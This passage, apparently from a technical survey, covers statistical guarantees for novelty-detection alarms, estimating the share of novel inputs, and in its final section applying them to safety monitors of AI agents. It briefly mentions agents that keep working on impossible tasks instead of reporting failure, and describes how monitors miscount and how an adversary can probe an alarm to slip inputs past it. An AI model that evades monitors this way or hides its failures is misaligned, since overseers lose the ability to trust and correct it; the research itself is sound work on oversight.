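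| MNIST | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 95.0% | 32.2% |

When 10% of the inputs were novel, recall was between 90% and 94% on most datasets, and at 40% it was close to the target on all of them. False alarm rates on the UCI datasets ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, depending mainly on how well the detector separated novel inputs from familiar ones. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), an earlier conference paper, reports a range of 3.6% to 26.9%, from samples of different sizes. It also reports similar results with a second detector, LODA.

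A high false alarm rate can make the guarantee nearly useless to the survey team. At the Tiny ImageNet rates, 1,000 larvae with 100 novel ones among them would produce about 665 alarms, 574 of them false. The taxonomist would have to examine two-thirds of the larvae and still miss nine novel ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest trying a detector better suited to the problem, or raising the share of novel inputs in the deployment sample before setting the threshold. That share doesn't have to match the share in later use, because the threshold depends only on the scores of novel inputs. A survey team could therefore set the threshold using streams where unfamiliar species are common, if the same unfamiliar species turned up elsewhere in the same proportions relative to each other.

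### A guarantee about the average novel input

An alarm with 95% recall can still miss every novel input of one kind. If mayflies make up 5% of the novel larvae and the detector scores them all as ordinary, the alarm will miss every mayfly but can still meet the target. In general, if overall recall is at least 1 − η, recall for a kind that makes up a fraction w of novel inputs is at least 1 − η/w. When η is 5%, this lower bound is 90% for a kind that makes up half of the novel inputs, 50% for a tenth, and 0% for a twentieth.

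Averages do hide differences like this in practice. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026), Lopes, Vieira and colleagues gave a language model profiles of some kinds of oil-well fault and tested whether it recognised other kinds as new. It recognised 89.7% of 611 events as new, but only 6 of the 11 in which hydrate (an ice-like solid) had formed in a service line. With so few events, the true rate for that kind could be anywhere from 28% to 79%.

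A high-probability guarantee can still leave the error rate above the target on some kinds of input because, like an average guarantee, it controls only the overall rate. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) examines software that watches surgical video and confirms that the surgeon has reached a safety checkpoint. With the threshold set for a false confirmation rate of 10%, the overall rate was almost exactly 10%, but the rate on videos that experts disagreed about was 17% to 21%. Switching from an average guarantee to a high-probability one left the rate on those videos at 17% to 18%.

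Controlling the rate separately for disputed videos worked, but for one version of the software it reduced the rate of timely confirmations from 33% to 11%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also warns that an overall guarantee can hold while a minority group exceeds the error limit, and proposes controlling the risk group by group. That requires labelled examples from each group, and a survey team has none for species it has never seen.

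The team could instead lower η to give even small groups some protection. Guaranteeing 90% recall for any kind that makes up at least 5% of the novel inputs would require an η of 0.5%. If that η were divided equally between q and ε, each sample would need about 126 million inputs at a 10% novel share.

### When the inputs change or someone chooses them

The guarantee applies only while novel inputs come from the same distribution N. Suppose a detector catches 98% of unfamiliar mayflies and 68% of unfamiliar caddisflies. If nine in ten novel larvae are mayflies when the team sets the threshold, recall is 95%. If the proportions reverse by autumn, recall falls to 71%, even though the team has seen both kinds before. The theorem gives no lower limit on recall for a species that arrives after calibration.

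Labelled novel inputs wouldn't be enough to guarantee that most novel inputs are caught. *CRC-Screen* (2026) uses sequences already labelled as hazardous to set a threshold for screening DNA orders. This guarantees average recall for new hazards drawn in the same way as the labelled ones, but not for hazards from a biological family missing from the calibration data.

The known inputs must also stay the same, because even a small change in them can cause a large error in the recall estimate. Suppose the lighting changes after the team collects its clean sample, and known larvae score slightly higher, so the fraction at or below the threshold drops by one percentage point. At a 10% novel share, the subtraction turns that into a nine-point error, so a threshold that appears to give 95% recall would actually give 86%.

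The false alarm rate can change by much more than one point. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) calibrated detectors on training data for a false alarm rate of 10%, but the rate on known test inputs averaged 19.4% across a wide range of settings.

Balachandran uses an upper limit on the novel share for the opposite purpose, to guarantee a maximum false alarm rate after the known inputs have changed. If at most 10% of the stream is novel, at least 90% is known, and a team can flag the highest-scoring 9%. Even if every flagged input were known, the false alarm rate would be at most 9/90, or 10%. The full method also allows for sampling error, but it doesn't guarantee recall.

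Balachandran also proves that no method without labels can guarantee both rates when the known inputs may change. Like Wald and Saria's proof, the argument compares two cases that produce identical data. Suppose 14.5% of a stream scores in a range where only 10% of known inputs used to fall. Either the known inputs have changed and nothing is novel, or 5% of the stream is novel and looks exactly like the highest-scoring known inputs. To keep false alarms at 10% in the first case, a method can flag at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the inputs in that range. It would then catch at most 69% of the novel inputs in the second case.

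A recall guarantee has no basis when an adversary chooses the inputs, because there is no fixed N. An adversary who can test inputs against the alarm can keep sending the ones that score below the threshold, and recall measured on last month's stream does not apply to those inputs. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial settings need a different form of safety guarantee.

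## Where can an upper limit on the novel share come from?

The recall guarantee needs an upper limit on π, but in general the clean and deployment samples can only provide a lower limit. If high anomaly scores are much more common among deployment larvae than among known larvae, some of the deployment larvae must be novel. If the two samples look alike, the deployment sample may contain no novel larvae, or many that resemble known ones.

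Cai, Jin and Low (2007), in *Estimation and Confidence Sets for Sparse Normal Mixtures*, show that strong assumptions don't remove this asymmetry. In their model, the scores of known inputs follow a standard normal distribution exactly, and each novel input's score is shifted upwards. An upper confidence limit on the novel share must still be 100%, because the shifts can be arbitrarily small. Nobody could tell a stream with no novel inputs from one where every input is novel and shifted by 10⁻ⁿ, where n is the sample size.

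### Lower limits from the two samples

Genovese and Wasserman (2004), in *A Stochastic Process Approach to False Discovery Control*, derive a lower limit from p-values. Flagging every p-value of at most t gives a false alarm rate of t. If G(t) is the fraction of deployment inputs flagged, the earlier argument that recall can't exceed 100% gives

π ≥ [G(t) − t]/(1 − t).

The team can only estimate G(t) from a sample of m deployment inputs. With probability at least 1 − α, the estimate is within ε = √[ln(2/α)/(2m)] of G(t) at every t simultaneously. The team can therefore subtract ε from the observed fraction, compute the right-hand side at every t and report the largest value. This value is a lower limit on π_min, and therefore on π, whether or not irreducibility holds.

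Suppose 5,400 of 10,000 deployment larvae have p-values of at most 0.5. At 95% confidence, ε is 1.36 percentage points, so at least (54 − 50 − 1.36)/0.5, or 5.3%, of the larvae are novel. With only 1,000 larvae and the same proportions, ε would be 4.3 points, and the lower limit at this cut-off would be zero.

The calculation assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same held-out sample. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023) derive the allowance for this case in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*. In their formula, n held-out inputs and m deployment inputs have an effective sample size of nm/(n + m), which is 5,000 when both samples contain 10,000. The allowance grows to about 2.1 points, and the lower limit in the example falls to 3.7%.

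An allowance of the same size at every t can hide a small novel share, however unusual the novel inputs are. Meinshausen and Rice (2006), in *Estimating the Proportion of False Null Hypotheses*, needed to find very small shares for a planned survey in which four robotic telescopes would watch 2,000 to 3,000 stars for the brief dimming caused by a small object passing in front. The survey would run about 10¹¹ tests a year and find between tens and a few thousand such events. Counting the events mattered more than identifying which ones were real.

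They make the allowance proportional to the standard deviation of the noise at t, which varies as √[t(1 − t)]. The allowance therefore shrinks as t approaches zero, where the p-values of very unusual inputs lie. Suppose 50 of 10,000 larvae are novel and all 50 have p-values below 0.001, along with about 10 known larvae. The constant allowance of 1.36 points is larger than the whole novel share of 0.5%, so the lower limit is zero. Under the large-sample approximation that Meinshausen and Rice use, the varying allowance at t = 0.001 is about 3.4 standard deviations, or 0.11 points. The lower limit is then about 0.4%, if we ignore noise from the held-out sample.

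Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, include that noise by simulation. They find the largest number of known inputs that a batch could contain:

1. For a candidate number r, draw random scores for the held-out sample and for r known deployment inputs, and compute the p-values. Any continuous distribution will do, because only the ranks matter.
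2. Repeat this many times, and find a curve that the number of p-values at or below t rarely exceeds at any t.
3. Reject r if, at some t, the real batch has fewer p-values above t than r known inputs should leave there.
4. Take the largest r that survives. At least the rest of the batch is novel.

The guarantee holds for finite samples, even if each novel input comes from a different distribution. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives lower limits that hold at the same time for every subset of a batch. After seeing its results, a team could pick out the larvae from one stretch of the stream and still get a valid lower limit for them.

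### Why no such calculation gives an upper limit

Blanchard and colleagues prove a general impossibility theorem. It considers only irreducible novel distributions, for which π equals π_min, so it isn't another version of the non-identifiability problem. The theorem uses three definitions:

- A distribution-free upper confidence limit is a rule that turns the two samples into a number. With probability at least 1 − δ, that number is no smaller than π, whatever K, π and the irreducible distribution N are.
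- K is weakly diffuse if, for every γ above zero, some set of inputs has a probability under K that is above zero but below γ. Every distribution with a continuous part meets this condition.
- The rule is non-trivial if there is at least one combination of a weakly diffuse K, an irreducible N and a π below 100% for which it returns a number below 100% with probability greater than δ.

The theorem rules out any non-trivial distribution-free upper confidence limit on the novel share. A rule that always returns 100% is valid but useless. When K is weakly diffuse, a valid rule can return a limit below 100% no more often than its permitted error rate.

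To see why, suppose a rule with a permitted error rate of 5% reports a limit of 20% or less in 90% of surveys of some stream. Suppose also that known larvae sometimes fall in a certain region, but only one in 100 million of the stream's larvae are found there. A second stream is identical except that no larvae ever fall in that region. In the second stream, the ratio of deployment frequency to known frequency is zero in that region, so the largest possible known share is zero and π_min is 100%.

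A sample of 10,000 larvae from the first stream has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one from the region. Samples from the two streams are therefore almost always indistinguishable, and the rule will report 20% or less in about 90% of surveys of the second stream too. It was allowed to be wrong in only 5%. As with the rare missing region described earlier, larger samples don't help. (The published proof removes the region only from the known component. Novel larvae may then remain there and keep π_min below 100%, so the version here removes it from the whole stream.)

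For any one stream, a good estimator approaches π_min as the samples grow, but the theorem means that the team can't tell from its data how close the estimate is.

Blanchard and colleagues note an exception when the number of possible inputs is finite. A team can then count each kind separately, and the resulting upper limit is useful if every kind is common enough in deployment to count. The earlier river example had only three kinds of photograph. If each sample contained 10,000 larvae in exactly the expected proportions, allowing for sampling error in every count would give a 95% upper limit on π_min of about 14%, compared with a true value of 10%.

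That still isn't an upper limit on π, because the same river data also fit a novel share of 30%. Sorting the photographs into a few cells doesn't avoid the theorem either. Sorting can lower π_min, so a limit calculated from the cells may be below the π_min of the photographs.

### Labelling a random sample

Labeling deployment inputs can overcome both this obstacle and non-identifiability, because labelers identify novel inputs directly instead of inferring them from a difference between distributions. Liu and colleagues also suggest using earlier data, but an earlier audit gives an upper limit on today's novel share only if that share hasn't risen since.

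Suppose a taxonomist examines 300 randomly chosen larvae and finds no novel ones. If the novel share were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit is about 1%. If the taxonomist finds some novel larvae, the limit is the share at which the probability of finding that many or fewer would be 5%.

| Larvae labelled | Novel larvae found | 95% upper limit on π |
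|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 500 | 5 | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% |

A team can't count on getting the result in the first row. If the true share is 1%, only about 5% of samples of 300 will contain no novel larvae. A more typical sample will contain three, which gives an upper limit of 2.6%.

These limits hold even if novel larvae closely resemble known ones, as long as the taxonomist can tell them apart. They also hold if the known species change in frequency between training and deployment. The sample has to be random, though, because labelling only the larvae that raised an alarm would show how many alarms were false but not how many novel larvae the alarm missed.

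The team can use the audit's upper limit in place of π when it sets the alarm threshold. If the audit limit and the recall theorem each hold with probability 95%, both hold with probability at least 90%. But even a large audit may leave the limit too loose. If an audit finds 100 novel larvae among 10,000, the limit is about 1.18 times the observed share of 1%. If 1% is the true share and the team is willing to miss 5% of novel larvae, then by the earlier formula even a perfect detector would flag at least 67% of known larvae.

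Removing that penalty would require a limit within about 5% of the true share. At a share of 1%, this would take roughly 100,000 labelled larvae, about 1,000 of them novel. Long before that, the team would have enough labelled novel larvae to set the threshold without estimating π.

### Setting the threshold from labelled novel inputs

Suppose an audit has found 29 novel larvae, and the team sets the alarm to flag anything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of them. Recall is then at least 90% with 95% confidence.

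Recall can fall below 90% only if all 29 larvae scored above the lowest-scoring tenth of novel larvae. Each had a 90% chance of doing so, so the probability that all 29 did is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. By the same reasoning, 59 novel larvae are enough for 95% recall and 299 for 99% recall.

At a novel share of 1%, a team would have to label about 2,900 larvae on average to find 29 novel ones, whereas the unlabelled method needs 34.6 million larvae in each sample to guarantee the same recall. For a 95% chance of finding at least 29, the team would need about 3,800 labels. It can also keep labelling until it finds 29, which doesn't affect the guarantee because the decision to stop depends on the number of novel larvae and not on their scores.

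Using the lowest of 29 scores as the threshold usually gives higher recall than the target requires. On average it catches 29 out of 30 novel larvae, or about 97%, but the extra recall causes more false alarms. With 100 labelled novel larvae, the team could use the fifth-lowest score and still have 95% confidence in a recall of at least 90%. Average recall would be about 95%, and fewer known larvae would trigger an alarm.

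Unlike the subtraction method, this method doesn't become less accurate when the known larvae change. Like the earlier guarantee, it assumes that future novel larvae come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and covers only the average novel larva.

### When the labels are wrong

Labelling errors make the upper limit too low if the taxonomist mistakes some novel larvae for known ones. Suppose the taxonomist recognises only 80% of novel larvae. Finding none in 300 then shows that at most 1% of the stream is *recognisable* novel larvae, so the limit on π is 1%/0.8, or about 1.2%. If nobody knows how often the taxonomist misses novel larvae, the audit gives no firm limit on π.

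Mistaking known larvae for novel ones makes the limit higher than necessary, which is safe. If the true novel share is 1% and the taxonomist calls 1% of known larvae novel, the taxonomist will label about 2% of the sample as novel. The team could correct for this if it had a reliable error rate, but overestimating the error rate would make the corrected limit too low.

Even rare mistakes of the second kind, in which known larvae are labelled as novel, can make a threshold based on the lowest score far too low. At these rates, 2,900 labelled larvae would include about 29 truly novel ones and 29 known ones labelled as novel. If the mislabelled larvae have typical scores for known larvae, the lowest of those scores will be near the bottom of the known range, and the alarm would flag about 97% of known larvae. A second expert could prevent most of this by checking only the 58 larvae labelled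 as novel.

That check wouldn't find novel larvae that the first expert had labelled as known. If the expert misses 20% of novel larvae, and those are the ones with the lowest scores, an alarm that catches 90% of the novel larvae the expert recognised catches only 72% of all novel larvae. To find the missed ones, a second expert would have to re-examine a random sample of the larvae labelled as known, which takes far more work because so few of them are novel.

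### Estimating how many inputs belong to unseen types

When every input has a type that anyone can read off without judgement, such as a product code or a species name from a DNA test, a sample of these types can give an upper limit on the share of future inputs whose types haven't appeared yet. This doesn't require a separate clean sample.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) gives the example of someone who has seen zebras six times, elephants three times and a lion once, and wants to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of types that appeared exactly once, which here is one in ten. Alan Turing's team used this estimator on a version of the same problem while deciphering Enigma messages in the Second World War.

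The estimator treats each sighting as if it were the next one. If we remove a zebra sighting, the other nine still include zebras, so that sighting wouldn't have been new, whereas the lion sighting would have been. Averaged over possible samples, the estimate is never below the true chance that the next sighting is new, and exceeds it by at most 1/n, where n is the sample size.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the estimator to study how often language models invent facts, gives a confidence bound for it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the true chance by at most

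1/n + 2.42√[ln(4/δ)/n].

Suppose a team identifies 10,000 larvae by DNA and finds 15 species that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next larva belongs to an unseen species is 0.15%. At 95% confidence, the bound adds about 5.1 percentage points, so the upper limit is 5.2%.

The actual error is usually much smaller than this. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, in large samples, the average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for any distribution of types. For 10,000 larvae, that is a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points.

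When new types have become rare, Maurer has a better upper limit. It uses T, the fraction of the latest m inputs that were new when they arrived. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of an unseen type is at most

2T + 2.87 ln(1/δ)/m.

If 10 of the last 5,000 larvae were the first of their species to be seen, the 95% upper limit on the novel share is about 0.57%, compared with 5.2% from the Good–Turing bound.

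The team could also list the species among the first 5,000 larvae and treat the other 5,000 as an audit sample. If 14 of those belonged to species missing from the list, the upper limit would be about 0.44%. Maurer's method does better when a new species is common. If one species first appeared in the second half and accounted for 200 larvae, the audit would count all 200 as new, but Maurer's method would count only the first.

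An upper limit is possible here because new types can't be mistaken for old ones, and because the sample would show signs of unseen types if they were common as a group. If they made up 10% of the stream, 10,000 larvae would almost certainly include many species that had appeared only once or had only just appeared for the first time. The impossibility proof also fails here, because removing a region that contains one larva in 100 million can raise π_min from 10% to 100% but hardly changes the chance that the next larva belongs to an unseen species.

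This chance equals the novel share if the training data are a random sample of the stream, or if the team adds every species it finds to the training set. Otherwise, the two can differ. If the training set is fixed and its species are on record, the team can count the deployment larvae whose species aren't on the list, as in any other audit. In every case, the limit for future inputs assumes that the mix of species stays the same.

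The upper limit can also be many times the true share when that share is small. If no species appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but unseen species may still exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator's relative error shrinks to zero for every distribution of species. This matters because the false alarm rate depends on the ratio of the upper limit to the true share.

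Photographs aren't labelled by type, and no two are identical. Maurer extends the method by choosing a distance r and counting a photograph as new if it is farther than r from every earlier one. The Good–Turing estimate becomes the fraction of photographs farther than r from all the others, with a typical error of at most √(7/n), or 2.6 points for 10,000 photographs. The limit based on recent arrivals still holds, so 10 new photographs among the last 5,000 would again give a limit of 0.57%. But a photograph of a mayfly that looks like a stonefly may be within r of an earlier one, so the limit applies only to photographs that look new, and π can be higher.

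## What happens to the alarm when the share is only estimated?

A survey team without an audit may estimate the novel share from its two samples and use the estimate to set the alarm threshold. If the estimate is p, the team looks for the threshold τ at which

[D(τ) − (1 − p)K(τ)] / p = q,

and expects the alarm to miss a fraction q of novel inputs. But D(τ) is really (1 − π)K(τ) + πN(τ). Substituting this and rearranging gives the fraction that the alarm misses:

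N(τ) = [pq + (π − p)K(τ)] / π.

Suppose 5% of larvae are novel, the team estimates 4%, and q is 5%. Suppose also that the detector separates novel from known larvae well, so nearly all known larvae score below the threshold and K(τ) is close to 1. The alarm then misses (0.04 × 0.05 + 0.01)/0.05, or 24%, of novel larvae, so recall is 76% instead of 95%.

The other 19 points come from underestimating the number of novel larvae. Among 1,000 larvae, 50 are novel, but the team believes that 40 are. It therefore expects 960 known larvae at the low end of the scale, where there are only 950. To reach 960, the subtraction counts the ten lowest-scoring novel larvae, a fifth of all the novel ones, as known. The alarm misses those ten, plus 5% of the other 40, which is two more.

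A stricter target doesn't help much. With q set to zero, the alarm still misses the ten larvae and recall is 80%. In general, K(τ) can't exceed 1, so with unlimited data an underestimate leaves recall at (p/π)(1 − q) or higher, and at exactly that figure if the detector is perfect.

A weaker detector loses less. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data*, derive an equivalent formula for problems such as detecting malicious software, where only the malicious examples have labels. In the notation used here, the miss rate exceeds its target by

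[(π − p)/p] × [K(τ) − N(τ)].

In the example this is 0.25 × 0.76, or 19 points. The second bracket is larger when the detector separates known from novel inputs better, so improving the detector also makes recall more sensitive to errors in the estimated share.

### Which error is safer?

The next table applies the formula to a perfect detector, with a true novel share of 5%, q at 5% and unlimited data.

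| Estimated share | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| 4% | 76% | 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 0% |
| 5.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| 6% | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% |

Overestimating the share protects recall, as it does for any admissible detector, but overestimating it by more than a narrow margin causes many false alarms. Among 1,000 larvae, the detector misses 12 novel larvae if the estimate is 4% and raises 665 false alarms if it is 6%.

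A team that cares most about safety should still prefer the overestimate, partly because it can measure the false alarm rate on its clean sample and notice that the threshold flags most known larvae. With the underestimate, neither sample would show that the alarm is missing a quarter of the novel larvae. This assumes that somebody has time to follow up the alarms.

An estimator that is right on average isn't enough. If it returned 4% half the time and 6% the other half, its average would be the correct 5%, but the alarm's average recall would be 88% and its average false alarm rate 35%.

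### Does any estimator reliably err on the safe side?

Most of the biases described earlier lower the estimate, which is the unsafe direction. The bootstrap and kernel methods tended to overestimate in the synthetic tests, but less so with larger samples. Larger samples wouldn't remove an underestimate caused by overlap.

The kernel method wasn't consistently biased upward on other data. Kumagai and colleagues ran it on eight datasets in which the class without labels, here the novel one, made up 80% of the unlabelled inputs. Four estimates were too low and four too high, ranging from 61.8% on the CIFAR-10 photographs to 90.4%. If a team used the 61.8% estimate to set a threshold for 95% recall, even a perfect detector would catch only 73% of the novel inputs.

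They report that their classifiers still performed well when trained with these estimates. On CIFAR-10, a measure of how well the classifier ranks inputs fell only from 0.578 to 0.571. That is encouraging for training, but the threshold can still be wrong even if the classifier ranks inputs equally well.

The SPY method consistently overestimated the share on the standard datasets, but by an uncontrolled amount. In the 2018 conference paper, Liu and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a method that guarantees an estimate above the true share, although they believed one was possible. Their 2022 paper instead cites the impossibility theorem from Blanchard and colleagues.

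### Five estimators in the threshold algorithm

Liu and colleagues ran their threshold algorithm with shares estimated by five methods: the bootstrap method, Lin and Long's classifier version of Patra and Sen's estimator, two ROC methods and SPY. They used the six UCI datasets from their earlier experiments, with novel shares of 10%, 20% and 40% and q set to 5%. For comparison, they ran the algorithm with the true share.

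They tried two set-ups. In the first, isolation forest scores always set the threshold. The bootstrap method also estimated the share from those scores, while the other four methods estimated it with a classifier trained on both samples. In the second set-up, classifier scores were used for both the threshold and the estimate. The classifier was a random forest, except in one of the ROC methods, which used kernel logistic regression.

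All the estimators except SPY mostly led to similar recall and false alarm rates. On the larger datasets, the estimated shares were generally closer to the truth, recall was closer to 95%, and the false alarm rate was closer to the one obtained with the true share. These differences may not be due to sample size, because the datasets also differ in how easy their novel classes are to detect.

Even the true share gave poor results on Covertype with isolation forest scores, so matching those results was a modest achievement. Those scores also caused the bootstrap method to underestimate the share there. The other estimators avoided that error, but the false alarm rate stayed high because the threshold was still set with isolation forest scores. Classifier scores were better for setting the threshold on this dataset. SPY's overestimates led to high false alarm rates.

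We can check the miss-rate formula against the tests with deliberately overstated shares. On Shuttle, with a true share of 20%, inserting the measured false alarm rates into the formula predicts a recall of 96.9% when the algorithm uses a share of 20.4%, and 98.7% when it uses 20.8%. Liu and colleagues measured exactly those recalls. Detector quality also affects how much recall rises when the share is overstated. Overstating a 10% share as 10.8% raised recall from 95.2% to 99.8% on Shuttle, but only from 91.9% to 93.2% on Covertype.

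They didn't deliberately understate the share. By the same formula, using 9% instead of 10% on Shuttle would have reduced recall to about 85.5%.

### The selection rule

Liu and colleagues' rule, described earlier, is to use the bootstrap estimate when it agrees with two others, and the ROC estimate when it doesn't. If a detector or classifier is known to suit the problem, they recommend using its scores, especially for setting the threshold.

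The rule is supported by their experiments but not by a theorem. It would have caught the Covertype failure, where the bootstrap estimate was far below the others. They don't define how close the estimates must be to count as similar.

The fallback to the ROC method is questionable for a team that puts recall first, because that method tended to underestimate the novel share in the paper's own synthetic tests. When the three estimates disagree, the rule therefore uses the method most likely to let novel inputs through. Taking the largest estimate would also have avoided the Covertype failure. It would cause more false alarms, and it still wouldn't guarantee recall, because overlap can make all three estimates too low.

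### "Practical" without a guarantee

Liu and colleagues conclude that combining these estimators with their threshold algorithm is a practical approach to real-world problems. Their evidence supports this when at least a tenth of the inputs are novel and the detector suits the data, but it doesn't extend to a share of 1%. It also concerns performance averaged over many pairs of samples, whereas a deployer gets one estimate from one pair.

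The recall theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires the true share or an upper limit on it, and an estimate is neither. The formula still gives a weaker guarantee if p is a valid lower limit on the share: with unlimited data, the alarm catches novel inputs amounting to at least p(1 − q) of the whole stream. With a lower limit of 4% and q at 5%, the alarm catches at least 38 novel larvae in every 1,000 larvae. The team can therefore state the minimum number of novel larvae it will catch, but not what fraction of them it will miss.

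### Later work on missed inputs

Kumagai and colleagues extend the theory for a known share. The recall theorem from Liu and colleagues assumes a detector that doesn't depend on the samples used to set the threshold. Kumagai and colleagues bound the error in the miss rate for every detector in a collection at once, so the bound also covers a detector trained on those samples, provided the collection is simple enough. The bound also limits how far the miss rate can fall below its target. If the share is wrong, the miss rate can be off by up to |p − π|/p even with unlimited data, and a team can't calculate this error without knowing π.

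Statisticians in genetics have proved, under strong assumptions, a guarantee that uses an estimated share. They look for genetic variants that affect a trait among a very large number that don't. The variants that affect the trait correspond to novel inputs, and missing them matters because many have small effects that add up.

*Efficient Signal Inclusion With Genomic Applications* (2018) controls the probability of missing more than a chosen fraction of the real signals. It rejects an older measure, the expected fraction of unflagged items that are real signals. If 1% of larvae were novel and the alarm never sounded, that fraction would be only 1%, even though the alarm had missed every novel larva.

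In *Weak Signal Inclusion Under Dependence and Applications in Genome-wide Association Study*, Jeng, Hu and colleagues (2022) set the threshold by subtracting the expected number of false alarms from the number of items flagged, much as Liu and colleagues do, and comparing the result with the estimated number of signals. They estimate this number from lower limits similar to those of Meinshausen and Rice. As the number of tests grows, the probability that the method misses more than the chosen fraction of signals approaches zero.

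The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The distribution of scores without a signal is known exactly.
- All scores are normally distributed, though they may be correlated in any way, and a signal shifts a score upwards.
- Even the weakest signal exceeds a minimum strength, by a margin that grows with the number of tests.

With 10,000 tests and signals in 1% of them, their formula puts the minimum signal strength at about 1.8 standard deviations if the scores are independent and 3.0 if they are strongly correlated. Assuming this minimum excludes the arbitrarily weak signals that made an upper limit impossible in the model of Cai and colleagues. A survey team would have to assume that every novel larva scores well above the typical known one, and a novel mayfly that looks like a known stonefly would violate that assumption.

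If the signals are too weak, their estimated number tends to be too low, which is the unsafe direction. *Weak Signal Inclusion Under Sparsity and Dependence* (2020), an earlier version of the work, notes that this happens because the estimate is built from lower limits.

Jeng and colleagues applied the method to 145 datasets from the UK Biobank, each covering 5,000 people, in which the standard analysis had found nothing. The method selected variants in 99 of them, and a study of 500,000 people strongly supported many of those variants. This is evidence that the selected variants are real, but it doesn't measure how many real ones the method missed.

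Recent work on novelty detection mostly uses an estimated share to control false discoveries, for which finite-sample guarantees are available. Marandon and colleagues prove that two versions of their method keep the false discovery rate below its target with an estimated share, even if the underlying classifier is poor. Gao and Roquain prove the same kind of control for their estimators. These guarantees don't carry over to a recall target, because the direction of estimation error that is safe for controlling false discoveries is unsafe for recall.

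*Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control* (Gao, 2026) comes closer to what such a team might want. The user chooses a target number of discoveries, and the method finds a false discovery level that should produce about that many. The team could use its estimate of the number of novel larvae as the target. But the guarantee still covers only the fraction of discoveries that are false. In Gao's main simulation, 200 of 1,000 items were real signals and the target was 100. The method made 102.9 discoveries on average, so it found at most about half of the signals. For targets above about 170, the false discovery level reached the simulation's 30% limit.

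Another line of work limits missed inputs by collecting labels during deployment, without estimating the share. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) addresses a problem with the usual threshold, which is set so that 95% of known inputs pass. On a standard benchmark, this threshold also lets through between 60% and 96% of novel inputs. The proposed system uses expert labels on some inputs to adjust the threshold, keeping the percentage of novel inputs that pass below a chosen limit while requesting as few labels as possible.

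*ASAT* (2025) updates the anomaly score as well as the threshold. Its confidence limits hold throughout deployment, even though the system keeps changing its score and chooses which inputs people label. The guarantee assumes that the experts label correctly and that the mix of inputs stays the same. If the mix might change, the paper suggests monitoring for a shift and restarting the procedure when one occurs, so that the guarantee applies separately to each stable period.

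## Can these estimates be used to monitor AI agents?

Here, an AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. At each step it reads its instructions and the latest result, then takes an action such as running a command or clicking a button. The record of all the steps is called a trajectory. Like the survey team, a company that runs an agent might want to know what share of the agent's inputs are of kinds that never appeared in its training.

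No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate what fraction of a language-model agent's deployment inputs lie outside anything seen in training. The closest work applies PU learning to agents for a different purpose, and it shows that such an estimate could be badly wrong.

### PU learning on an agent monitor's alarms

Safety monitors read agents' trajectories and raise alarms, many of them false. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, try to identify the false alarms. Their labelled class is 40 trajectories that the monitor passed and that are verified as safe. The flagged trajectories are an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe ones.

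One step of the method takes the region that looks most like the safe sample and divides the fraction of alarms that fall in it by the fraction of safe trajectories that do. This is the ratio D(S)/K(S) again, so apart from sampling error, it should be an upper limit on the safe share of the alarms.

| Dataset and monitor | Ratio | True safe share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench, AgentDoG 1.5 | 2.4% | 53.6% |
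| ATBench, Granite Guardian | 2.4% | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe, AgentDoG | 1.0% | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe, StepGuard | 1.3% | 39.4% |

If the ratio were used as an estimate, it would put the unsafe share at 98% or 99%, but the true share was between 42% and 61%. The comparison is approximate because the true shares come from a separate set of alarms in each setting, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

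Yan and colleagues don't present the ratio as an estimate of the safe share. The monitor passed every trajectory in the safe sample and flagged every trajectory in the other pool, so the safe trajectories in the two groups differ systematically. A company would introduce the same bias if it built its known sample from trajectories that raised no alarm.

The method is still useful for ranking alarms. When reviewers could check only 27 of 510 alarms, they found about 23 false ones on average using the method's ranking, compared with 12 using the monitors' own scores.

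### Request, step or trajectory

The novel share depends on what counts as one input. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps each, and 100 of them contain five novel steps each. The novel share is 1% of steps but 10% of trajectories. If the novel material appeared only partway through, on a web page or in a tool's output, the novel share of users' requests could be zero.

Counting steps also gives long trajectories more weight. Suppose 2% of tasks are novel, familiar tasks take 20 steps, and novel ones take 100 because the agent gets stuck. Novel tasks then account for 9.3% of steps. Agents do get stuck like this. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists among its anomalies agents that continue with an impossible task instead of reporting that they can't do it.

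An alarm that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, 39% of familiar 50-step trajectories would raise at least one alarm if the errors were independent. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, avoid this by setting the threshold on whole trajectories. They want to stop trajectories that will end in a wrong answer, using scores from a verifier, a model that rates each step. Their procedure is:

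1. Collect trajectories that ended in a correct answer.
2. Record the highest warning score that each one reached at any step.
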